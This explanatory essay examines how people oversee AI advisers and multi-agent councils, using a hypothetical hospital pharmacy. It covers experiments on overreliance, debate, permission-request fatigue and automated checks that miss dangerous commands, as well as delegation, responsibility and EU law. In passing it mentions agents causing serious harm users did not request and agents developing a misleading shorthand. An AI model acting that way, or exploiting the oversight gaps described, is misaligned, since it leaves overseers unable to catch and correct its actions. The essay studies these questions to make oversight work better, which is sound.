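Berger and colleagues compared the tree with the usual format, in which a person sees the AI's advice and then decides. They used ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. Doctors had looked for skin cancer and bowel lesions, and other participants had judged deepfake videos, news headlines, online reviews and the risk that an offender would be arrested again. The tree was more accurate in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points overall.

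The tree still usually did better when the advice came with explanations. It did better than 11 of 16 versions of explained advice, about as well as two and worse than three. All three were in a test where people had to spot fake hotel reviews. People were right only 51% of the time without help, so the second person was hardly better than chance.

The advantage comes from what happens when the person and the AI disagree. With ordinary advice, people whose first answer was wrong adopted the AI's correct answer in only 34% of cases. When the AI was wrong and they were right, they kept their own answer in 80% of cases. Let $h$ be the share of correct opposing advice that people accept and $f$ the share of wrong opposing advice that they accept. Then the accuracy of ordinary advice is

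$$\pi_{\text{advice}} = p_H p_A + p_H(1-p_A)(1-f) + (1-p_H)p_A h$$

In the example, with $h = 0.34$ and $f = 0.20$, this gives 75.4%, which is worse than the AI alone.

The 82.6% is too optimistic because people and AIs tend to find the same cases hard. In the data, the second person sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right, but rejected its answer in only 47% of those where it was wrong. With those rates, the tree in the example is right 79.6% of the time, which is about as accurate as the AI alone and still about four points better than ordinary advice.

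When the AI was wrong, decisions made with the tree were correct 11.9 points less often than those made with ordinary advice, and 17.2 points less often than those made without any AI. When the AI was right, they were correct 10.4 points more often than with ordinary advice. The AIs were right 77% of the time, so in 1,000 decisions the tree would gain about 80 correct answers and lose about 27 compared with ordinary advice. If each lost answer did three times as much harm as each gained answer prevented, the benefit would be gone. This could easily happen in the pharmacy if the council's mistakes mostly leave weak drugs on the wards. The hospital should therefore find out which mistakes its council tends to make before it adopts the tree.

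The tree also needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task, and it makes sense to give that role to the most experienced staff. When Berger and colleagues paired people from the weakest third with someone from the strongest third, the tree did 17 points better than the weaker people did with AI advice. When the second person was also a weak performer, it did about one point worse.

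Berger and colleagues calculated the tree's results by combining answers that people had given separately without AI; no one in these datasets took part in a tree. In a real tree, the second pharmacist would know the case was disputed, which might make her more careful or lead her to guess which side the director had taken.

The tree also lets the second pharmacist overrule the director by siding with the council, even though the director is the principal. Berger and colleagues can fairly say that a human supports every final answer, but that human may not be the one with formal authority. The hospital could treat the second opinion as advice and let the director decide, but then she might just keep her first answer.

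### Do overrides help?

In the ten datasets, people who disagreed with the AI and kept their own answer were more often wrong than right. The averages work out as follows for 1,000 cases:

- In about 130 cases, the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. People kept their answer 80% of the time, which preserved about 104 correct answers.
- In about 210 cases, the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. People kept their answer 66% of the time, which preserved about 139 wrong answers.

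Only 43% of these overrides were right. If people had followed the AI in every disagreement, they would have been right about 35 more times in 1,000. Recchia and colleagues found a similar shortfall when 192 people questioned a language model about law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. The participants' final answers were right 71% of the time, compared with 75% for the model alone.

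People in the advice experiments rejected good advice, but Claude Code's users approve nearly everything. A likely explanation is that people in the experiments had an answer of their own to defend, while users who click through permission requests usually don't. Both groups are poor at telling good AI output from bad. Asking people to trust the AI more would correct some of the 139 wrong answers but make some of the 104 correct ones wrong.

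Better AI makes the balance worse unless people become more selective. The next table is based on three assumptions: people are right 70% of the time, their mistakes are independent of the AI's, and they accept and reject advice at the rates found in the datasets.

| The AI is right | Good overrides per 1,000 cases | Bad overrides per 1,000 cases | Accuracy with ordinary advice | Accuracy of the tree |
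|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 112 | 158 | 75% | 83% |
| 90% | 56 | 178 | 78% | 87% |
| 95% | 28 | 188 | 79% | 89% |
| 99% | 6 | 196 | 80% | 91% |

People would probably learn to follow a very good AI more often, so the last rows exaggerate the damage. But the director would have to become very selective for her overrides to break even. If the AI were right 95% of the time and she still kept 80% of her correct answers, she could keep at most about 10% of her wrong ones.

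The tree has this problem too. With people who are right 70% of the time, it is less accurate than the AI alone once the AI is right more than about 84% of the time. Beyond that point, a human decision needs a justification other than average accuracy, such as the ability to prevent a rare disaster. With the 95% AI, the benefit of a good override would have to be almost seven times the harm of a bad one. That may be true for a contaminated drug, but it is hardly true for an order of bandages.

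This is a reason to prefer overrides based on a specific fact, such as when the director phones the storeroom and hears that the backup thermometer showed 15 degrees. The datasets don't separate these from overrides based on a general feeling. An override based on new evidence should do better than average, because the council never had that evidence. As the council improves, the director's right to overrule it remains just as important, but she should need a better reason to use it.

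### Arguing the other side

An AI devil's advocate is an agent instructed to argue against the council's recommendation, regardless of which side has the better case. It could help a director who would otherwise hear only one side, but it could also talk her out of a correct answer. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) reports that a language model's counterarguments could reverse people's judgements on moral dilemmas. People changed their minds more often when they had little confidence or found the dilemma difficult. The dilemmas had no correct answer, so the changes show that the arguments were persuasive, but not whether they improved people's judgement.

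Recchia and colleagues came closer to a test with right answers. Half of their participants read the model's arguments for both possible answers before they questioned it. This made no significant difference to overall accuracy, but these participants moved less towards the model's answer and were right more often when the model was wrong. However, their stated probabilities fitted the facts less well. The model was GPT-3.5, and a newer one might argue for a wrong answer far more convincingly.

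In this kind of debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a person decides who is right, whereas council members who debate each other then vote on the answer. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this with 507 people and questions about little-known technical subjects. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and another for a false one, and each had three short turns.

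Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. The starting figure is below 50% because about half of the participants began with a false belief about the general subject. There was no real change in accuracy when a single AI argued for one of the two statements (51.3% before, 48.8% after). *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a similar result from an earlier experiment, in which people who judged claims about COVID-19 were right 70.1% of the time after a debate and 60.0% after hearing from one AI.

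These comparisons somewhat overstate debate's advantage. The single AI was told to argue for the false statement about half the time, while a real adviser would hopefully be right more often than that. Each debate also included the right answer by design. If the council debates "recall" against "no recall" when the best choice is to withdraw the vials from one refrigerator, even a perfect judge can't choose it. And 57.6% is still a poor score when guessing between two options would get 50%.

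Groups did better when their members voted separately. Carro and colleagues raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3% by combining several people's answers after a debate and giving more weight to confident answers. When some of the participants discussed the debate in small groups, their accuracy barely changed, going from 63.0% to 62.2%. So if three pharmacists read the same debate, they should probably write down their answers and confidence before they talk. The hospital shouldn't hand the judging to a cheaper, weaker AI model, because weaker models gained nothing comparable from debates in most tests, and some became less accurate.

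Confidence was also a better sign of being right after debates than in the programming experiment. In Carro and colleagues' data, people whose confidence was at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone. This may be because the debate had shown them the case against their answer, while nothing had alerted the programmers to a silent defect.

### What the director should see

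Most of the procedures so far change the point at which the director forms her view. She also needs a page that makes checking easy. Any dissent should appear beside the recommendation, with its reason. The reason alone may not be enough, because every adviser in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment explained its prediction, and people still kept more of their own answers, both right and wrong, when one adviser dissented. Phrasing the reason as a question that someone can answer may help more. For example, the director can work out whom to call from "What was the temperature while the sensor was out?" but not from "member 5 has concerns about storage".

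A running list of open questions, like the one in Turkstra and colleagues' discussion tool, could serve the same purpose. Users of the tool said the list encouraged them to think more deeply.

The page should also mark which members relied on the same source, since their agreement counts for less. The hospital can get this from its record of each member's evidence, and the director can read it in a few seconds. The nearest evidence is about sources in general: *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which explanations made users rely more on a language model's answers, while sources helped them reject wrong ones. An experiment on shared sources would have to show people the same unanimous verdict with and without the mark.

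### Fewer and better pauses

If vigilance drops with every request, a hospital should reserve its requests for the steps that matter most, such as destroying a batch. But fewer requests won't be enough, because even early in a session, Anthropic's testers let through about 83% of the dangerous commands. The request also has to make the person think. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests offering several actions to choose from instead of one to approve, or asking what evidence would change the person's mind. It also suggests grouping related actions so the person can review them together. The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that people engage more with a whole plan than with its separate steps, although they may reject plans for reasons of taste.

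To decide which actions need a pause, Claude Code's new default uses an automated check for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. In the test with the paid testers, this check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It missed 116, and the testers had caught only 6 of those, so adding their review to the check would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

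Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

At the pharmacy, the requests sent to the director could drop from dozens a day to two or three, and she might read those properly. But she would no longer see anything the check wrongly let through. The hospital could ask someone to review a random sample of the actions the check let through each week, to learn how often it is wrong.

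### Practice, rotation and planted errors

Most remedies for lost skill are old ones from aviation and industry. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi recommend that people regularly do the underlying task without AI, switch between assisted and unassisted work, and take breaks before their attention fades. In the pharmacy, each pharmacist could decide one suspected case a week from the original documents, without the council. The pharmacists would keep their skill, and the hospital would get an independent answer to compare with the council's.

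Mitchell and colleagues base their argument for these measures on earlier research and don't test them. Practice probably preserves skill, but nobody knows how much practice a pharmacist needs to remain able to catch a council's mistakes. A reviewer who has just rotated in knows less about how the council usually behaves and may miss a recurring error that the previous reviewer had learned to look for.

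Planted errors measure vigilance more directly. The hospital could sometimes change a figure in a council's recommendation, for instance from 8 °C to 25 °C, and see whether the reviewer notices. If she misses it, she may need a break or more training. The software must then stop the false recommendation before anyone acts on it, as in Anthropic's test, where no dangerous command ran whatever the testers clicked. The hospital should tell reviewers that it plants errors, or they will feel tricked when they find out. If the planted errors are too frequent or too obvious, reviewers may learn to spot them instead of real mistakes.

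### Scoring overrides against outcomes

A falling number of overrides could mean that the council has improved or that the director has stopped reading. To tell the difference, the hospital should record her first answer, the council's verdict, her final decision and her reason for it, and what later turned out to be right. It can then count good and bad overrides in the same way as for the ten datasets.

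The outcome is the hardest entry to fill in. If the director recalls a batch, the hospital can test the returned vials, but if she doesn't, patients may use up the whole batch before anyone tests it. The hospital would then learn which recalls were needless but miss many cases where a recall was needed and not made, which would make the director's recalls look worse than they are. It could avoid this by having the laboratory test a few vials from every suspect batch, whatever she decides.

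The score would also rest on too few overrides to judge one director after a few months. At the rate in the ten datasets, 100 decisions would include about 24 overrides. If 10 of those were right, the director's true success rate could be anywhere from about 22% to 63%. Several hospitals could, however, pool their records to see which kinds of override tend to help.

Some evidence suggests that feedback on outcomes improves checking. Dissanayake and colleagues showed the programmers, after their first three tasks, whether their finished code worked. The share of silent defects the programmers fixed rose from 27.8% in the first round to 51.4% in the second. But all of them got this feedback, so part of the gain may have come from practice or from discovering that the tasks contained hidden defects.

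A record of overrides also tracks the employees who make them. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an employer could use it for performance reviews, and that people start working toward a measure once it becomes a target. A pharmacist who loses her bonus after a needless recall will hesitate before ordering the next one. It would be safer to use the record for training and for adjusting the council, but not for decisions about pay.

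### From one adviser to a council

Only the evidence on showing dissent comes from people advised by panels of AIs. The tests of forcing functions, the hybrid confirmation tree, arguments for both sides, permission requests and feedback all used a single AI, and the debates used two copies of one model. Some of these results should carry over to councils. The director can tire of a council's permission requests just as she can of a single agent's, and the hybrid confirmation tree needs only one AI verdict, which a council can also supply.

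The effects of other procedures could change when a council replaces a single adviser. A unanimous council puts more pressure on people than one adviser does, so writing down an answer first may protect the director less. But a council can show her a real disagreement, while a single model has to invent the opposing case. A hospital could test these effects by running the tree on old cases with known outcomes. It would only need its pharmacists to judge those cases without seeing the council's verdict.

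| Procedure | Evidence | Tested with a panel of AIs? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge before seeing the verdict | Often reduces overreliance, but failed with 373 people in psychiatric risk decisions | Used by Tsuchiya and Baba, but not compared with other orders | Time and frustration |
| Read the evidence before the verdict | Indirect | No | Reading time |
| Hybrid confirmation tree | 4.45 points better than AI advice across ten datasets (Berger and colleagues) | No | A second person in 22% to 49% of cases; about 12 points worse when the AI is wrong |
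| Arguments for both answers | No overall gain, but better when the AI was wrong | No | More reading, less accurate probabilities |
| AI debate with a human judge | From 41.3% to 57.6% correct | No, two copies of one model | The right answer may not be among the two |
| Dissent with its reasons | People keep more right and more wrong answers; effect of the reasons themselves unknown | Yes | Some good advice lost |
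| Marks for shared sources | Indirect | No | A record of each member's sources |
| Pauses only before grave steps | Refusals of dangerous commands fell from 17% to 5% as requests piled up | No | Nobody sees what the filter misses |
| Rotation and practice | Skilled people catch more, but the procedures are untested | No | Staff time |
| Planted errors | Reveal missed mistakes; effect on later decisions unknown | No | Risk of acting on a false recommendation |
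| Overrides scored against outcomes | Detection rose from 28% to 51% after feedback, without a control group | No | Slow results, surveillance of staff |

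## Who answers for a decision that a council shaped?

When member 2 took the wrong temperature limit from a certificate, a weakened drug stayed on the wards for a week. An inspector can't question member 2, and a court can't make it pay compensation, so people or organisations have to answer for the decision. But the director can blame the council, the hospital can blame the firm that assembled it, and the firm can blame the companies that made the council's models. Those companies can reply that the firm used a general-purpose product for medical work.

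### Four relations to one harm

Part of the difficulty is that "responsible" can mean at least four things, and each may lead to a different person.

| Relation | What it takes | Who it could be in the pharmacy |
|---|---|---|
| Causing the harm | Without this act or omission, the harm would not have happened | Member 2, which misread the limit; member 4, which didn't check it; the director, who approved the recommendation |
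| Being responsible | Someone knew or should have known of the danger and could have acted otherwise | The engineer who let member 4 confirm figures without opening the documents; the director, if she approved without reading |
| Being accountable | A duty to explain the decision to others who can judge it and impose consequences | The director, to the hospital's management; the hospital, to the inspector |
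| Being liable | A legal duty to pay compensation or accept a penalty | The hospital, to the patients; perhaps the assembling firm, to the hospital |

On most accounts of responsibility, and in current law, an AI agent can appear only in the first row.

A person can also stand in one of these relations without the others. If the director had opened the certificate but the supplier had printed the wrong limit on it, she would still have to explain her decision, but she would have done nothing wrong. If the laboratory had found the fault before any patient received the drug, a careless approval would still have been careless, but there would have been nobody to compensate. A hospital usually has to pay for its employees' mistakes at work even if its managers made none.

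The makers of the models are furthest from the harm. A better model might have read the certificate correctly, so their product contributed to the outcome. But they may never have known that anyone was using the model to check drug limits.

### Many hands, no hands, and the nearest hand

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson argued that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. He called this the problem of many hands. Thompson rejected holding the person at the top responsible for everything, since that person often couldn't have known what was happening below. He also rejected holding the whole group responsible, because that treats the official who objected like the one who ignored the objection. He wanted to judge each person by their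 own contribution, what they could have known, and whether they were free to act differently.

On this view, "it would have happened without me" is a poor excuse. In a four-to-one vote, no single vote changes the result, so each of the four human voters in the majority could truthfully offer that excuse. If it were accepted, nobody would be responsible for a decision that all four supported. The main reply to the problem of many hands is that responsibility isn't a fixed amount to be divided. All four voters can be fully responsible, and so can the manager who set up a procedure in which nobody had to check the facts.

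That reply works well for a committee of people. In a council of AI agents, software casts the votes, so we have to look for who is accountable among the people who chose the members, wrote their instructions and connected them to the stock system.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias thought there could be cases where nobody can fairly be held responsible. *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) starts from the usual reason for holding a machine's maker or operator responsible: they can control the machine and predict what it will do. A machine that learns follows rules that no programmer wrote, so its maker can't fully predict it. Blaming the maker would then be unfair, but nobody else has more control over it. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that its ordinary ways of assigning responsibility don't cover all the harm these machines do.

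The strongest reply is that people can predict a kind of mistake without predicting each instance. Suppose tests show that the model behind member 2 misreads 2% of certificates, and the pharmacy has it read 300 a year. Nobody can say which ones it will misread, but the hospital should expect about six mistakes a year. If the hospital runs the council without a check that would catch them, it is responsible for that choice. The reply is weaker for behaviour that no test suggested, such as two agents developing a misleading shorthand. There may be a gap in responsibility in such cases, although a court can still order someone to pay, because liability doesn't always require fault.

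Another response is to design the system so that the gap doesn't open. Liu and Xu trace the idea of meaningful human control to debates about autonomous weapons, where the campaign group Article 36 introduced the term in 2013. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven later linked the idea to two conditions for moral responsibility. The process that leads to an action must respond to reasons for and against it, and the person must own that process. The director's decision meets the first condition if a reading of 15 °C from the backup thermometer would have led to a recall. To own the process, she would have to understand how the council works and accept her part in it.

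Blame may also fall on a person who had very little control. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, calls this person's position a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame and protect the system and its makers. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, after which much of the blame fell on the operators. A light on their panel had gone out when the signal to close a valve was sent, so they believed the valve had closed, although it was still open.

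The director who finds fourteen approvals on her list at ten to six is in the same position. Her name is in the record, but someone else decided what the list would show and how much time she would have. The main objection to Elish's idea is that the metaphor could excuse operators who, as sometimes happens, have control and neglect to use it. So whether a person is a crumple zone depends on whether they could have changed the outcome, which is also the test for ratification.

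### Passing authority down and accountability up

Suppose the director asks the chair to replace a bad batch. The chair passes the task to a purchasing agent, which orders from a supplier's agent, which hires a courier. Tomašev and colleagues warn of an "accountability vacuum" in long chains like this, because nobody can reasonably expect the director to audit an agent several steps away. They propose a framework that narrows authority as tasks move down the chain and passes accountability back up.

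When an agent delegates a task, it may pass on only the permissions that the task needs. If the purchasing agent can spend €5,000 and read the ward addresses, it might give the courier one address and no permission to spend. An agent may also be allowed to do a task but not to delegate it. For high-stakes work, permissions expire when the task ends, and a sudden drop in an agent's reliability cancels them along the whole chain.

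As results pass back up the chain, each agent checks the work it delegated and signs a report on it. The chair would check the purchasing agent's work and the signed evidence that the purchasing agent had checked the supplier's, but it wouldn't inspect the courier directly. Each agent answers for the whole task it accepted, even if a subcontractor was at fault. The hospital would claim any loss from the party it has a contract with, and that party would claim from the next party in the chain.

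Tomašev and colleagues add "liability firebreaks", named after the strips of cleared land that stop a forest fire from spreading. At a firebreak, an agent has two options:

1. It accepts full liability for everything that happens further down the chain, which in effect insures the user.
2. It stops and asks the human principal for new authority.

Irreversible tasks need stricter firebreaks than reversible ones. In the pharmacy, a sensible place for one would be just before the supplier's deadline for free cancellation.

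An agent has no money of its own, so in practice its operator or an insurer has to accept the liability. Suppose the failed order costs the hospital €60,000. The hospital recovers this from the assembling firm, but the firm's contract with the model's maker limits claims to the €3,000 the firm paid in fees. The firm then bears the other €57,000, even if the model made the mistake. A firebreak that relies on contracts covers losses only up to the contracts' limits and what the parties can pay.

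Errors discovered late are another problem. In the framework, an agent's side deposits money before the agent starts work, and the principal has a fixed period to dispute the result. An error found after that period lowers the agent's reputation score but may not cost its operator any money. A three-day dispute period, for example, would have ended before the laboratory tested the drug.

Stopping to ask the director has the opposite weakness, since it sends the decision back to someone who may approve it without reading it. Tomašev and colleagues recognise this and want the system to require a justification only when the stakes or the uncertainty are high. They haven't tested the framework in practice.

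It also suits a chain of agents better than a vote among them. If five voting members rely on the same faulty summary, each may have done exactly the task it accepted, so that no individual member has failed. The person who gave all five the same source then has to answer for the result. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) finds that responsibility for managing the risks of agents is spread across developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects, none of which can ensure safety alone.

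### What the EU AI Act will require

The European Union's AI Act assigns duties by role. The provider develops an AI system and offers it under its own name, and the deployer uses it. If a firm sells a hospital a finished council, the firm is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. A hospital that assembles its own council can be both.

The rules on logs and human oversight don't apply yet. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them and entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems in listed areas such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices. They were delayed partly because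 technical standards were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

Even then, the rules may not cover the pharmacy's council, because they apply only to high-risk systems. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) reports that the Commission expected these to be 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market. A council that judges a drug batch probably falls outside the high-risk areas the Act lists and isn't part of a regulated device. A council that decided which emergency patients to treat first would be high-risk. Even if the rules don't cover the pharmacy's council, the hospital can use them as a checklist.

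The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system after its sale and check how it operates. The article lists specific contents, such as the identity of the people who verified a match, only for certain biometric systems. It doesn't mention council members, votes or dissent. A firm that assembles a council might therefore argue that logging the chair's inputs and outputs is enough, although such a log wouldn't show that member 2 misread a limit. A hospital that wants each member's first answer logged should require that in the contract.

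**Oversight.** The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to build and deliver the system so that the people who oversee it can do five things, as far as this is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
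- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state"

To interpret a council's output correctly, a person should know that five votes from one model are not five independent opinions. A council is also harder to halt safely than a single program. If the director stops the agents after two of three wards have returned their vials, the third ward still has the drug.

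The provider's duty about automation bias is limited to enabling people to remain aware of it, which a warning in the manual might do. The provider doesn't have to show that people resist the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the duty falls on the provider, although the bias occurs at the deployer, under the deployer's workload and routines. The duty is also hard to enforce, because proving that someone relied too much on an AI usually requires knowing the right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that future standards refer to current research on the bias and hold both the provider and the deployer to account.

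Article 14 also requires two people to separately confirm certain biometric identifications before anyone acts on them, with exceptions for police and border control. Both must be natural persons, so agreement among AI agents wouldn't count as either confirmation.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think that the system presents a serious risk even when used as instructed, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use of the system. Read literally, this means suspending the whole council, so removing one member might not be enough.

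According to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, organisations often assume that an organisational chart meets the requirement for overseers. A chart can show that the pharmacy director has authority, but not that she has training in how councils fail or enough time to read. Although the article doesn't mention time, it would be hard to call an overseer supported without it.

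The hospital might also become a provider by accident. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, anyone who changes the purpose of an existing AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. This would apply to a hospital that bought a general research council and used it to prioritise emergency patients. The original provider would have to share its technical documentation, explain known failure modes and give access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A vendor that includes this restriction in its terms can therefore leave the hospital to meet the provider's duties without this help. In June 2026 the EU's AI Office was still drafting guidelines on how responsibilities divide along the AI value chain, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

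None of these articles determines who compensates a patient, but the EU's new Product Liability Directive partly does. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a link between them, but not that anyone was careless. A court may presume the link if technical complexity makes it too hard to prove. If several companies are liable for the same damage, each is liable for all of it. The patient wouldn't have to find out which member of the council failed. The directive excludes free software developed outside any business, so a hospital that builds on a hobby project may have no manufacturer to sue.

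### When the recommendation is already the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises, with safeguards such as the right to have a person review the case.

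An organisation could try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign whatever the software recommends. The leading judgment on this is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), from the EU's Court of Justice. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor credit score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a score and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that the score itself is an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it.

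Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes two of the court's reasons. A low score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases", and treating the score as only preparation would have created a way around Article 22. In practice, the bank also couldn't explain a score that SCHUFA had calculated. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* adds that the court read Article 22 as a general prohibition, which applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

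Article 22 protects people, so it doesn't apply to a decision about a batch of a drug. But suppose a recall leaves 250 doses for 400 patients. A council ranks the patients from their records, and a pharmacist signs the list. If the pharmacist almost always accepts the council's rankings, a court could treat the ranking as the decision and the firm that produced it as the decision-maker. By the same reasoning, if the council's chair relies heavily on an outside company's risk score, that score could be the automated decision.

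The judgment sets no percentage above which reliance becomes "strong", and a high rate of agreement alone doesn't show whether the pharmacist checked the cases.

The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in November 2025. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital rights group EDRi, reports that a draft from the member states dropped what the group considered a weakening of the article. Noerr's *Digital Omnibus AI is nearing the finish line* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Commission and the member states disagreed substantially over the wider GDPR reform.

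California defines human involvement more precisely. In September 2025, its privacy regulator completed rules for businesses that use automated technology in significant decisions, such as hiring and lending. The rules apply if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A human counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Businesses that already use the technology in this way must comply from January 2027.

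For a company whose council screens job applicants, the second condition is the most demanding. A recruiter who reads only the chair's summary may have analysed only the output. The first condition matters too, because a recruiter who assumes a unanimous vote is almost certainly right doesn't know how to interpret the vote. These conditions come close to the test for ratification, although they don't mention time.

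### When may a board rely on advice?

Company law has long dealt with decision-makers who know less than their advisers. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, section 141(e) of the General Corporation Law protects board members who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers, employees and committees. It also protects reliance on "any other person" if the board members reasonably believe that the matter is within that person's professional or expert competence and the company chose the person with reasonable care.

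In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court denied this protection to directors who had approved the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting. They had relied mainly on a 20-minute talk by the chief executive and hadn't read the merger agreement. The court found them grossly negligent because they hadn't informed themselves, even though they had the right to make the decision and had formally made it.

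In a hospital that is a Delaware corporation, this rule would protect board members but not the pharmacy director, who is an employee. It would also not change the hospital's own liability to patients. It is also unclear whether a council of AI agents counts as a "person" with professional competence. It would be safer for a qualified officer to examine the council's work and report to the board, so that the board relies on the officer. But if the officer only forwards the chair's text, a court might question whether the board had any expert judgement to rely on.

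To take reasonable care in choosing a council as an adviser, a board should know how the council performed on similar questions, how often its unanimous answers were wrong and which model each member runs on. It should also see any dissent, because a board that knew of a serious objection and didn't ask about it would find it harder to show good faith.

### The strike on a school in Minab

A case from war raises the same questions with far more at stake, though it did not involve a council. In the American and Israeli war on Iran in 2026, a strike on a school in the city of Minab killed about 120 children. US forces were using Maven, a Palantir targeting system with AI features, which helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports in which US officials blamed old intelligence, unheeded warnings, and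 overreliance on AI. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November.

Palantir says no evidence shows its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Palantir and the officials can both be right. Software can work as intended and still present an old record of a building, which staff may trust more than they should. Over-reliance would then be a failure in how people used the system, or in a design that made checking difficult, rather than a malfunction.

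Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. His first statement covers formal authority, but not whether the person who approved this target had current images, saw the warnings, or had time to consider them. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but many teams may have worked at once, so the time anyone spent on the school can't be calculated from that average.

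The public evidence therefore supports very few conclusions about who was responsible. Old intelligence could have caused the strike without any AI. If the person who approved the target never saw the warnings, the people who failed to pass them on may be more responsible. Outsiders can't judge either possibility without published findings, and public accountability in the sense used here has hardly begun.

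### Does it help to name one person?

Many organisations respond to these problems by naming one person who answers for each decision. This has some experimental support. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, had students perform a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes made mistakes. Students who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias than the others. Naming one person also lets an inspector know whom to ask, and it avoids the problem of the two pharmacists who shared a decision and each checked less.

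But the effect depends on what the person has to justify and to whom. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, reviewed many such experiments. People thought more carefully when they knew in advance that they would answer to a well-informed audience that cared about how they decided, not only about the result, and whose opinion they didn't know. When they knew the audience's opinion, they tended to adopt it. If the hospital's management has praised the council in public, the director may find it safer to agree with the council than to examine its work.

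Blame for bad outcomes could have the same effect. If she follows four of the five members and the drug turns out to be weak, she can say anyone would have done the same, but a needless recall against their advice would be her mistake alone.

Ben Green (2022) objects more broadly in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, which examines 41 such policies and argues that people mostly can't perform the oversight the policies require. The policies can then make a faulty system look safe and shift blame from the agency and its vendor to front-line staff. Green would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm before adopting it, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and to submit that justification to public review. Under this approach, before the hospital made any pharmacist answerable for catching the council's mistakes, it would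 have to test whether its pharmacists catch them.

A fatal crash in 2018 shows why neither side is entirely right. A self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking away from the road. Prosecutors charged the driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but not the company. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) named the driver's distraction by her mobile phone as the probable cause. It also listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures, poor supervision of drivers and lack of measures against automation complacency as contributing factors. The driver could have watched the road, so she was not simply taking the blame for a system she couldn't control. But punishing her did not change the company's procedures, which could have led to the same inattention in the next driver.

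Naming one person to answer for a decision seems worthwhile if that person has the evidence, time and power to decide differently, and if the questions afterwards are about how they decided. The hospital should also name the people who chose the council's models, wrote its instructions and set the director's workload, since tracing a failure to a step in the run won't identify them.
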